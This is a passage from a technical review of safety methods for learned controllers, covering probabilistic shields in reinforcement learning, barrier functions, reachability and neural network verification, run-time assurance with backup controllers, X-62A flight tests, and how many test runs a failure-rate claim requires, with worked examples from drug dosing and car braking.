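A shield that compared the third column with the original limit of 0.01 at each step would allow three fast steps. The remaining budget of 0.0020 is more than "slow" uses, so a randomised policy could still choose "fast" at the third step about 34% of the time, bringing the total risk to exactly 0.01.

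If engineers know only that the failure probability of "fast" lies between 0.002 and 0.006, a robust shield uses the worst value, 0.006. One fast step and two slow ones then have a total risk of 0.0080, while two fast steps and one slow one have 0.0130, so the shield allows only one fast step. This is overcautious if the true value is 0.002, because even three fast steps would have a total risk of 0.0060. But a shield that used the middle value, 0.004, would allow two fast steps and break the limit if the true value were 0.006.

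### Strict guarantees with a known model

The shield of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall adds the remaining budget to the state. When the policy chooses an action, it also chooses a budget for each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these budgets may not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its lowest achievable risk. They prove that every policy that acts on the enlarged state and meets these constraints reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p, the limit set at the start. This holds during and after training. They also prove that the best shielded policy approaches the best safe policy as the estimates of β become exact, provided that some policy is safer than the limit requires.

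The theorems require a finite model with the correct probabilities for everything relevant to safety. The tests covered six simulated tasks with 81 to just over 100,000 states and limits from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded policies stayed within the limit throughout training. On the grid tasks they also earned nearly the full reward, but where the shortest path was dangerous, they learned much more slowly than unshielded policies. CPO and another standard constrained algorithm seemed to learn the constraint but earned less reward. Even the strictest limit, for managing a data buffer, was ten times looser than the illustrative requirement.

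Heck and colleagues proved that a shield with access only to the policy's past and present choices can't be both safe and fully permissive, meaning that it never interferes with a safe policy. Suppose each episode starts in one of two equally likely rooms. Each room has a safe exit and an exit that always leads to failure, and the allowed failure probability is 50%. A policy that takes the bad exit in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When a policy heads for the bad exit in room 1, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in room 2. It has to block the bad exit in at least one room, so it will interfere with a policy that was safe. The same conflict arises for any limit strictly between 0% and 100%. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall avoid it by having the policy divide the allowed failure probability between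 the rooms in advance.

Heck and colleagues examine several ways to handle the conflict. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in the other room, so it never blocks a safe policy but can exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour there, so it is safe, but in their experiments it was about as restrictive as an absolute shield. A better method builds a list of permitted choices from the policy's earlier episodes. It adds a choice only if the worst policy that the list would then allow still meets the limit.

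They tested this method on four simulated tasks, again with a fully known model. The table shows results at a limit of 20% for policies trained without regard to safety. Each cell gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the policy's choices that the shield allowed. The "one-state" shield compares the risk of each action with that of the safest action in the same state.

| Task and number of states | No shield | Absolute | One-state | Built from earlier episodes |
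|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 15 | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% |
| Power management, 797 | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% |
| Drone delivery, 1,859 | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Larger drone delivery, 87,000 | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% |

The one-state shield blocked almost no actions in two tasks and broke the limit in both. The shield built from earlier episodes met the limit in all four tasks, was much less restrictive than the absolute shield, and ran at least 700 checks per second, which is fast enough for most uses.

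Engineers must wait until an episode ends to update such a shield. Heck and colleagues prove that updating it at every step can let unsafe policies through, even if each version is safe on its own. In the two-room example, a shield updated at every step would allow the bad exit in whichever room the episode began.

### Learning the probabilities from samples

Nobody knows the exact probability that a given dose will cause a given change in blood pressure. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each unknown probability with a confidence interval calculated from samples. The result is a robust MDP, which specifies a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible transition probabilities for every state and action. For states that are not already unsafe, the equation for the lowest achievable risk becomes

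$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\beta(s')$$

as if an opponent picked the worst probabilities in the set after each action. The shield then keeps a budget as before. If the true probabilities lie within the sets, every policy that obeys the shield meets the limit in the true task. With intervals that are all correct with 95% confidence, the theorem gives a guarantee of the same form as the illustrative requirement.

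Samples cannot prove that an event is impossible. The researchers therefore assume either that the user knows which transitions can occur, or that every possible transition has a probability above some known minimum. The second assumption is doubtful in medicine, where a severe drug reaction could be rarer than any minimum the user would set.

They tested the method on two versions each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action. With few samples, policies lost much of their reward under the robust shields, and in a slippery version of Pacman no shield could meet the limit at all. With many samples, rewards were close to those under a shield built from the true model. Shields built on single best estimates often broke the limit with small or moderate numbers of samples. But they measured safety on only 15 episodes at a time, and 15 episodes without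 a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with violations in up to 18% of episodes, so the case for the robust shield depends on the theorem.

The samples also came from a simulator, and the intervals account for sampling error but not for differences between the simulator and the real world. Meeting the illustrative requirement would take far more data. If an action never caused a failure in 20,000 samples, the upper end of its 95% interval would still be about 0.00018, nearly twice the risk allowed for a whole episode. A robust shield would therefore have to block any action that could cause a failure directly. Dividing the 5% chance of error among thousands of intervals makes each one wider still.

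### Shields that adapt during training

A company without a good simulator has to collect its data in the real world, so it needs protection before it has a model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the user knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. The method estimates the probabilities while the policy trains and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. In the standard setting, the shield allows an action if the policy can then stay safe for 100 steps with an estimated probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest action and those nearly as safe.

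This shield doesn't account for risk taken earlier in an episode, so there is no proven limit on the episode's total risk. One of the methods for estimating probabilities has a statistical guarantee, but the default method doesn't. The shield also doesn't fully protect training. In 5% of steps, the program picks a random action without checking it against the shield, an average of five unchecked actions in a 100-step episode. When the researchers limited the random choices to actions the shield allowed, the learned policies missed better routes in two of the five test tasks.

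The tasks had between 202 and 2,000 states, and each experiment was repeated 100 times. In the largest task, where an agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the unshielded policy failed in 99.2% of episodes and the shielded one in 3.9%. But shielding reduced the average reward from 30.4 to 8.3. With a shield that used the true model, the average reward was 19.9 and the failure rate was 4.5%. In a task with a choice between two long roads, the shielded policy took the safe road and never failed. But with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the other road and failed 40% of the time, because the shield could not detect the danger that far ahead.

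The shield's caution also made results worse in an aircraft task. The policy first found a mediocre route, and the shield then kept it there because the estimates for less familiar states were more uncertain. Updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the final failure rate from 7.0% to 12.9%.

### Replacing the model with a learned cost estimate

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, do without a model of the task. A neural network called a critic learns to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action. The shield gives the policy a cost budget d and mixes in the action that the critic rates safest whenever the policy would otherwise overspend. For a policy that starts with this budget, and a critic whose own estimate does not already exceed it, the theorem bounds the expected discounted cost by

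$$d + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor for costs and Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions.

With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies the error by 200. If a failure has a penalty of 1 and everything else has a penalty of 0, keeping the second term below 0.0001 requires the critic's error never to exceed 0.0000005. No test can establish this for a neural network with continuous inputs, because Δ includes the error in unvisited states. Discounting weakens the bound further, since a failure after 500 steps counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one.

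The tests used six standard simulated robot tasks, with average cost limits of 5 or 10 and three training runs per task. The shielded policies stayed within the limit throughout training in the two speed-limit tasks, and after a short initial period in the two circling tasks. In the two hardest tasks, which involve driving to a goal past hazards, the average cost was near or below the limit, but some runs probably exceeded it. Most competing algorithms had higher costs. These results are good for a method without a model, but keeping the average cost below 5 or 10 gives little assurance against rare failures.

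### Proofs with adjustable parameters

For a system that obeys known physical laws, engineers can prove a rule safe for all values of an unknown quantity and insert better bounds as measurements arrive. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a train that must stop before a point e on the track. It is at position x with speed v, accelerates at rate A, brakes at rate B, and can change its mind every T seconds. The shield allows acceleration only if

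$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e$$

The left side is where the train would stop if it accelerated for one interval and then braked. Suppose it travels at 20 m/s, accelerates at 0.5 m/s², brakes at 1 m/s² and decides once a second. It needs at least 230 metres of free track. If engineers know only that the brakes achieve at least 0.8 m/s², it needs 283 metres. As measurements raise the lower bound on braking, the shield allows acceleration closer to the stopping point, and the original proof remains valid.

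Each bound inferred from noisy measurements has some chance of being wrong. The shield subtracts this chance from a total safety budget, for example one in a million, and stops tightening the bounds when the budget runs out. To prevent cherry-picking, the program must set the measurements' weights before reading their values, and it can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. The main theorem is that a system starting in a state covered by the proof remains safe forever with probability at least 1 minus the budget.

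A budget of one in a million is a hundred times stricter than the illustrative requirement, but it covers only the risk from misleading measurements. The theorem assumes a "compatible" environment, in which the real train follows the modelled equations and the sensor noise has the stated distribution. Ice on the rails could violate this assumption. Feng and colleagues applied the method to four case studies with continuous states, including a train that learns to drive on a fixed circuit. The method suits trains better than patients, because no equation describes a patient's response to a drug as accurately as equations describe a train's motion.

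### How wrong the model may be

A proof about a shield holds only for the model it uses, and small errors in that model add up. Suppose the model assigns at most a fraction η of the probability to the wrong next states at each step. The true failure probability over T steps can then exceed the calculated one by as much as Tη. Even if model error could use up the whole illustrative requirement, the 3,000 steps of minute-by-minute dosing would require η to be below about 3 in 100 million, and no hospital has enough data to show that a model is that accurate.

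This calculation is pessimistic because it treats every error as dangerous. Errors that exaggerate the danger only reduce the reward, so engineers can deliberately overestimate the risk, as in the robust shield, which uses 0.006 for "fast". The probabilities also matter most in states close to failure, so engineers can concentrate their measurements there.

Wider intervals do not help if the model omits something important. If it includes blood pressure but not a second drug that changes the patient's response, the true probabilities may lie outside every interval. A frozen sensor causes a similar problem, because the shield then checks the action against the wrong state. Operators can look for such errors by comparing predicted and actual counts of events that are more common than failures. If the model predicts 50 drops below a warning level in a month and 90 occur, the difference is very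 unlikely to be due to chance, and the hospital should stop relying on the shield until engineers have found the cause.

### Hazards that the rule leaves out

A shield protects only against the hazards its rule describes, and it can make other hazards more likely. For example, if the rule for a drug that raises blood pressure forbids dangerously low pressure but not high pressure, the shield would replace a low dose with a higher one whenever the pressure might fall too far, which could contribute to a stroke.

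Designers usually derive the rules from the list of hazards. In the dosing example, the hospital's list included both too much drug and too little, and one rule with one budget can cover both. Clinicians can read such a rule and object to it, which is much harder to do with a penalty in a reward function. Rules can also conflict and leave no permitted action, so Feng and colleagues require a proof that at least one action is always available while the model's assumptions hold. Designers also need to specify what the system does when those assumptions fail, such as holding the last dose and calling a nurse.

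### When caution makes the policy useless

In Heck and colleagues' corridor task with a limit of 5%, every safe shield allowed only 2% of the choices of the policy trained without regard to safety. The shield replaced the other 98%, so an operator would in effect have been using the replacement actions as the policy. In the experiments, tracking the budget and collecting more data both reduced unnecessary blocking. Training with the shield in place also helps, because the policy learns to earn reward within the limits instead of relying on actions the shield will block. Whoever approves the system should ask how often the shield intervenes. If it intervenes on most steps, the evidence should concern the replacement actions, and the hospital may not need the learned policy.

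These shields also need a finite list of states, which limits what they can do. Ten measurements with ten levels each give 10 billion combinations, while the largest models in these tests had roughly 100,000 states. But a shield needs only the variables in its rule and the variables that predict them. Blood pressure, the current dose and the time since the last dose change, with 50 levels each, give 125,000 states, close to the largest size tested. The hospital would then have to show that these three variables are enough to predict a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

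## Verifying continuous controllers and switching to a backup

A shield needs a finite list of states, but the speed of a car or the altitude of an aircraft can take any value in a range. Control engineers can write proofs directly from the equations of motion, so one proof covers infinitely many states. If a controller is too complicated for such a proof, they can add a monitor that hands control to a simpler, trusted backup while recovery is still possible.

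### Stability and barriers

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system is stable, meaning that it returns to a target state after a disturbance. V gives every state a number, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls along every path the controlled system can take, the system must approach the target. Suppose a controller shrinks the deviation of blood pressure from its target by 10% a minute, and V is the square of the deviation. V then falls by 19% a minute, and a deviation of 20 mmHg shrinks to 7 mmHg in ten minutes.

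V never rises, so if it starts below some level, it stays there. But some states below that level may be dangerous. For example, a drone can reliably return to its hovering point and still hit a wall on the way.

A control barrier function proves that the system stays in a safe set. The function h is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. In every state x, the controller must have some action u available for which

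$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the edge of the safe set, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it has to fall more slowly, and at the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all. If the controller always picks an action that meets the condition, h after time t is at least h(0)e<sup>−αt</sup>, which is never negative.

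A safety filter lets a learned policy's action through if it meets this condition and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. Engineers usually derive h from the equations of motion. A barrier fitted to sampled runs, as in the method of Prashant and Easwaran, gives a statistical guarantee instead.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is d metres from a stationary obstacle, travels at speed v, and can brake at up to b. Its stopping distance is v²/2b, so a natural barrier function is the distance left over:

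$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 50 m and 20 m/s, with an assumed braking capacity of 6 m/s², the margin is 50 − 400/12 = 16.7 m. If the car brakes at rate u, the margin changes at a rate of −v(1 − u/b). With α equal to 1 per second, the barrier condition becomes

$$u \ge b\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right) = 6\left(1 - \frac{16.7}{20}\right) = 1.0 \text{ m/s}^2$$

The filter therefore demands gentle braking now and would demand the full 6 m/s² once the margin was gone.

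If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 400/8 = 50 m, which leaves no margin. Only full braking from this moment on would prevent a collision, but the filter commands a quarter of that. An emergency brake that engaged only when the assumed margin reached zero would start 33.3 m from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at 11.5 m/s, or about 42 km/h.

The proof covers only trips on which the brakes achieve the assumed rate. If the other assumptions hold, the probability of hitting the obstacle is at most the probability that the brakes fall short of that rate. An operator can then meet the illustrative requirement by showing that they fall short on at most one trip in 10,000. This is often easier than testing the policy directly, because every hard stop provides a measurement of the braking rate, while most test trips show only that nothing went wrong.

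### Every state the system can reach

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach within a given time. The system is safe for that time if this set contains no unsafe state. Suppose the car's distance is between 48 and 52 m, its speed is between 19 and 21 m/s, and its brakes achieve at least 5 m/s². The longest stopping distance is 21²/10 = 44.1 m, which is less than 48 m, so the car can stop in every case. If the brakes might achieve only 4 m/s², the longest stopping distance is 55.1 m and the proof fails.

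For most systems the exact set of reachable states has a complicated shape, so programs enclose it in a simpler one, such as a box. The enclosure adds states that the system can't reach, and later steps start from the enlarged set. After many steps the enclosure may overlap with the unsafe states even though the system is safe. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods for systems with neural network controllers often had large errors of this kind. These errors cause false alarms, but they never make an unsafe system look safe.

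Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the largest possible safe set. It assigns each state a value, which is the smallest safety margin that will ever occur under the best possible controller and the worst possible disturbances. The safe set contains the states whose value is at least zero. Computing these values usually requires a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. An aircraft model with eight variables and 100 levels for each would need 10 quadrillion cells.

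Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) replace the grid with neural networks in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. Their program learns the safety value and the task together, so that the policy pursues reward only where it can remain safe. The convergence analysis covers finite sets of states, actions and disturbances. In simulated control tasks with neural networks, the policies had "near-zero" safety violations. This is a good experimental result, but it is weaker than a reachability proof, which would rule out violations altogether.

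### Checking the neural network itself

When the controller is a neural network, engineers also need to know what outputs it can produce across a region of inputs. A verifier computes bounds on the outputs that hold for the whole region, whereas testing even a million points leaves the inputs between them unchecked.

A tiny network shows the method. Most networks contain units that output ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network computes

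$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

and the engineers want to prove that y is at most 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1.

1. The verifier bounds each unit. Both can output anything from 0 to 1, so their sum is at most 2. This is not enough for a proof, because the calculation ignores the fact that both units depend on the same x.
2. It splits the region at zero. For negative x, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y is at most 1. The same holds with the units reversed for positive x. The property is true in both halves and therefore everywhere.
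3. If the property were "y is at most 0.9", no amount of splitting would prove it. A search would soon find x = 1, where y is 1. Such an input is a counterexample, and anyone can check it by running the network.

This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch-and-bound. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs or units, so the verifier may run out of time on large problems before it finds an answer.

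The historical test case is a group of small networks that researchers built to replace a very large table of advice for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the relative position, heading and speed of two aircraft, and its outputs score five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to prove, for example, that some of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft approaches from straight ahead within a stated range. They also found inputs for which networks violated other properties.

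These results concern the advice given at one moment. They do not show that the advice keeps two aircraft apart over time, which also depends on how the aircraft move in response.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

The field's annual competition still includes ACAS Xu among its 25 problem sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table shows the range of sizes.

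| Problem | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability of a controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 |
| Neural certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway from camera images | 203,000 | 4 |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | 150,000 |

The table lists the problems that the competition set, and a tool gets no points for a problem it can't finish in time. The largest network is also easier to verify than its size suggests, because the property concerns small changes to particular photographs, sometimes to a single pixel. A proof of stability has to hold throughout a region of states, which is why the networks in the stability problems are so much smaller.

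Researchers also simplify the controller's environment to make such proofs possible. In the drone problem, the equations of motion are a small neural network trained to approximate a drone that moves in two dimensions. In the taxiing problem, a second network generates the camera images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent everything else affecting the image. The verifier then considers four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only images that this network can generate, and a real camera might record glare or a puddle that the network never produces.

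The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, replaces simple intervals with linear bounds that track how outputs depend on inputs, and it runs on graphics processors. Its developers report that a new technique more than halved both the problem size and the running time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions. Some tools in the competition do not always give proofs. SobolBox relies on sampling and may declare that a property holds without proof, and one method in the tool NNV gives only probabilistic guarantees. An assessor who receives a "verified" network should ask which method produced the result and what region of inputs it covers.

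Some tools also handle the closed loop, in which the network's output changes the state and the new state becomes its next input. CORA, for example, can check whether a network keeps a car at a safe distance over a period of time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch-and-bound to such loops with nonlinear equations of motion. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial for engineers on using the winning tool on controllers.

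### Limiting a controller that nobody has verified

Many learned policies are too large for these methods. Run-time assurance instead limits what the policy can do. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998 and Sha applied to aerospace in 2001. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over when a monitor detects that the system is approaching a limit. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents the same design as a way to restrict a learned controller's authority without verifying the controller.

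The monitor has to switch while the backup can still keep the system safe, so engineers first work out the states from which it can. For the car, the backup is full braking and those states are the ones with a positive margin. The monitor must also allow for delay. Suppose the policy is accelerating at 3 m/s² and half a second passes between the sensor reading and full braking. In that time the car covers 10.4 m and speeds up from 20 to 21.5 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s², it then needs another 38.5 m to stop, for a total of 48.9 m. At a distance of 50 m, the monitor therefore has to switch almost immediately, although the formula without delay gives a margin of 16.7 m.

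Like a human supervisor, run-time assurance allows the policy to fail more often. If the policy steers towards a collision on one trip in 100, run-time assurance may fail on at most one takeover in 100 to meet the illustrative requirement. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 takeovers without a failure. Engineers can provoke takeovers on a test track instead of waiting for them over 30,000 trips, as long as the provoked situations resemble the ones that the policy causes.

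The calculation doesn't hold if one fault makes both the policy and its protection fail, as with the frozen sensor in the dosing example. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such shared faults are common in learned components and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces them. The car's monitor, for example, could use radar instead of the camera that the policy uses.

Choosing a backup is harder in hospitals because a patient has no safe default state comparable to a stopped car. Stopping a drug that supports blood pressure can be fatal, so the backup for a dosing policy would have to be another way of dosing, such as a simple rule approved by clinicians. Without equations that accurately predict how patients respond, the evidence that this rule is safe would have to come from clinical experience.

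### What the protective parts must be shown to do

The main published standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which ASTM lists as active. ASTM wrote it with drones in mind but says that parts of it may suit crewed aircraft. It applies to any "complex function" that developers have not assured by the usual methods, including a learned policy. The following summarizes its requirements for the protective parts.

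| Part | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Input manager | It checks that data are valid and mutually consistent before the other protective parts use them |
| Monitor | It evaluates the system continuously, detects behaviour that will lead out of the safe state, and selects a suitable backup in time |
| Switch | It obeys only the monitor, and exactly one controller is in charge at every moment |
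| Backup | It uses only checked data, is ready when the monitor selects it, and keeps the system within its limits |

The developer also has to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts during a switch, and detect failures of the protective parts. A good monitor raises few false alarms and doesn't switch back and forth rapidly. ASTM advises against using this protection to make up for a badly designed policy.

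A central idea is coverage. For each backup, the developer determines the set of operating points where it is proven to keep the system safe, and for each monitor the set where it is proven to detect misbehaviour. The covered region is

$$D_{RTA} = \left(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\right) \cap \left(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\right)$$

where RF stands for the backups (recovery functions) and M for the monitors. If emergency braking works up to 25 m/s on dry and wet roads, and the monitor works up to 20 m/s in any weather except snow, the covered region is dry and wet roads without snowfall, up to 20 m/s. The system may operate only there.

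The formula alone does not guarantee that the backup will solve the problem the monitor detects. For example, a drone might have a monitor that detects low altitude and a backup that turns away from forbidden airspace. Both would cover the same point, but turning would not correct the low altitude. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision of the standard, add the condition that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable backup.

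Under the standard, if the function would require development assurance level A, the level for catastrophic failures, then so do the monitor, the switch and the backup. The learned policy does not have to reach that level, and its developers can revise it after certification with less re-approval. One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with a conventional system as the first backup and the human pilot as the second. Following the standard does not amount to certification, and an aviation authority would still have to accept the argument for each aircraft.

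### Flight tests

The best-known flights of learned controllers with this kind of protection took place on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The Air Current describes a safety system from the 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board.

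In December 2022, AI agents flew the aircraft in 12 tests, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). An official credited the safety trips with allowing engineers to revise an agent and fly it again within hours. In 2023, agents fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the safety pilots never had to use their own switch in these fights. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* announced 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, in which an agent used data from an operational sensor to approach a live target.

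Even if all 27 intercepts were free of serious failures, the rate of serious failures could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. Edwards Air Force Base reports that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the earlier flights did not test a single fixed policy. The safety trips stayed the same throughout, so the flights are better evidence for the reliability of the trips than for that of any one agent.

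A hard switch interrupts the mission. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the same aircraft. Their system repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the present state x. It then calculates

$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{ h_b(\varphi_b(T,x)),\ \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h(\varphi_b(\theta,x)) \right\}$$

where φ<sub>b</sub>(θ, x) is the state after θ seconds of the manoeuvre and T is its duration. The inner minimum is the smallest margin to any limit during the turn, and the other term shows whether the turn ends in a state that is known to be safe. If h<sub>I</sub> is at least zero, an escape exists.

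The system mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, giving the backup a weight of e<sup>−βh<sub>I</sub></sup>, where the constant β sets how early it intervenes. The weight is almost zero far from the limits and rises to 1 at the edge, where the backup has full control. If the weight is 0.25 while the pilot demands 4 g and the backup 1 g, the aircraft receives a command of 3.25 g. Singletary and colleagues cite a proof that this mixing keeps the modelled aircraft within its limits.

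The 14 tests took place over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break the limits, for example by trying to climb above 22,700 feet and dive below 18,700 feet. The system kept the aircraft within both altitude limits, although it bobbed up and down near them. Singletary and colleagues report success in every test, but the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. They explain that the real actuators behave in a more complicated way than those in the model, which also treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. A margin on the commanded g-force would have prevented the overshoot.

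None of these flight tests used a learned controller. The proof covers any reasonably smooth commands from any source, and a hostile pilot is a demanding substitute for a faulty policy. But a neural network could change its commands much faster than a pilot can by hand, so it needs separate tests.

### Training with a filter and then removing it

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used a barrier filter to train a humanoid robot and then deployed the policy without it. During training, the filter corrects the proposed velocity v whenever it breaks the barrier condition:

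$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{(-\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot v)\,\nabla h}{\|\nabla h\|^2}$$

Here ∇h is the direction in which the margin h grows fastest. Suppose the robot is 1 m from an obstacle, α is 0.5 per second, and the policy proposes walking straight at it at 1.5 m/s. The filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s. At 0.2 m, it would allow only 0.1 m/s. The reward also penalizes the policy whenever the filter intervenes, so the policy learns to propose safe velocities itself.

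They tested the parts of the method separately on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows how often the agent succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | With filter in use | Without filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter alone came to depend on it, and did worse without it than a policy that had never had one. Adding the penalty largely solved this problem, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. The resulting 92.7% success rate is close enough to the 91.9% achieved by training with the penalty alone that the difference could be chance, so the penalty may account for nearly all of the improvement in this setting. Training with the filter helped more clearly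 when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion. With no filter in use, the success rate was then 91.7% for the policy trained with the filter and 87.6% for the one trained without it.

The robot, a Unitree G1, then avoided obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, which a policy without the barrier training failed to do. The hardware results don't include the number of trials, so they show that the robot can do these things but not how often it fails.

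Removing the filter gives up a guarantee that holds whatever the network outputs. With the filter in place, Yang and colleagues prove that after k time steps of length Δt

$$h_k \ge (1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)^k\, h_0 - \frac{\mu}{\alpha\,\Delta t}$$

where μ is the largest error from treating h as a straight line during one step. The margin can therefore fall below zero only by the last term, which shrinks as the steps get shorter. The proof assumes that the robot moves exactly at the commanded velocity and stays within a bounded region, so it was never a guarantee for the whole machine. But within that model it covers situations that never came up in training. Without the filter, nothing forces the network's output to meet the barrier condition, and the case for safety rests on the situations that somebody tested.

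In principle, a verifier could restore the guarantee by proving that the network meets the condition throughout a region of states. Even without its first layer, the robot's network has about 166,000 parameters, 600 times as many as in the Lyapunov problem in the 2025 competition. Its inputs also include earlier measurements.

Yang and colleagues removed the filter partly because noisy estimates of the robot's position make it unreliable, and partly because filters can take too much computing time. The second reason matters little here, since the formula for a single obstacle takes almost no time to evaluate. Noise is a real difficulty, but the policy relies on noisy measurements without the filter too. If the position estimate is never wrong by more than 10 cm, engineers can subtract 10 cm from h and keep the filter. An operator who needs the guarantee could train the policy in the same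 way and leave the filter on, though it would seldom have to intervene.

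## Measuring failure rates by testing

The proofs behind shields, barrier functions and backup controllers all rely on assumptions about such things as the brakes, the sensors or the patient. Test runs of the finished system check those assumptions and can also reveal problems the engineers overlooked. They measure the failure rate without needing a model of the task, but this takes many runs.

### How many runs the requirement takes

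Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each episode, independently of the others. It then completes n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For 95% confidence, a policy at the limit must have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For the illustrative requirement, n is 29,956 episodes. For aviation's limit of 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour, n is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

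One failure during the test adds about 17,500 episodes to the total. The table shows how many episodes are needed for each number of failures the developer agrees to tolerate. The last column gives the chance that a good policy, with a true failure rate of one in 50,000, passes the test.

| Failures tolerated | Episodes needed | Chance that the good policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
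| 1 | 47,400 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 93% |

The shortest test would reject this policy almost half the time, even though its failure rate is one-fifth of the limit. A developer who can run a longer test should therefore plan one from the start. Extending a test after a failure gives an unacceptable policy a better chance of passing. If the developer plans 30,000 episodes, sees one failure and continues to 47,400, a policy exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and every further extension raises that chance.

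*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested, so retraining the policy after a failure resets the test count to zero. A small fix to ordinary code may leave most of the program unchanged, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the failure.

The formula also requires independent episodes. Suppose a developer simulates 30,000 stays by running 300 virtual patients 100 times each. If failure depends only on the patient, this amounts to 300 tests, and a run with no failures shows only that the failure rate is at most one in 100.

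### Why very low rates are out of reach

One of the best-known arguments against relying on tests comes from Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10<sup>-9</sup> during a ten-hour mission. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

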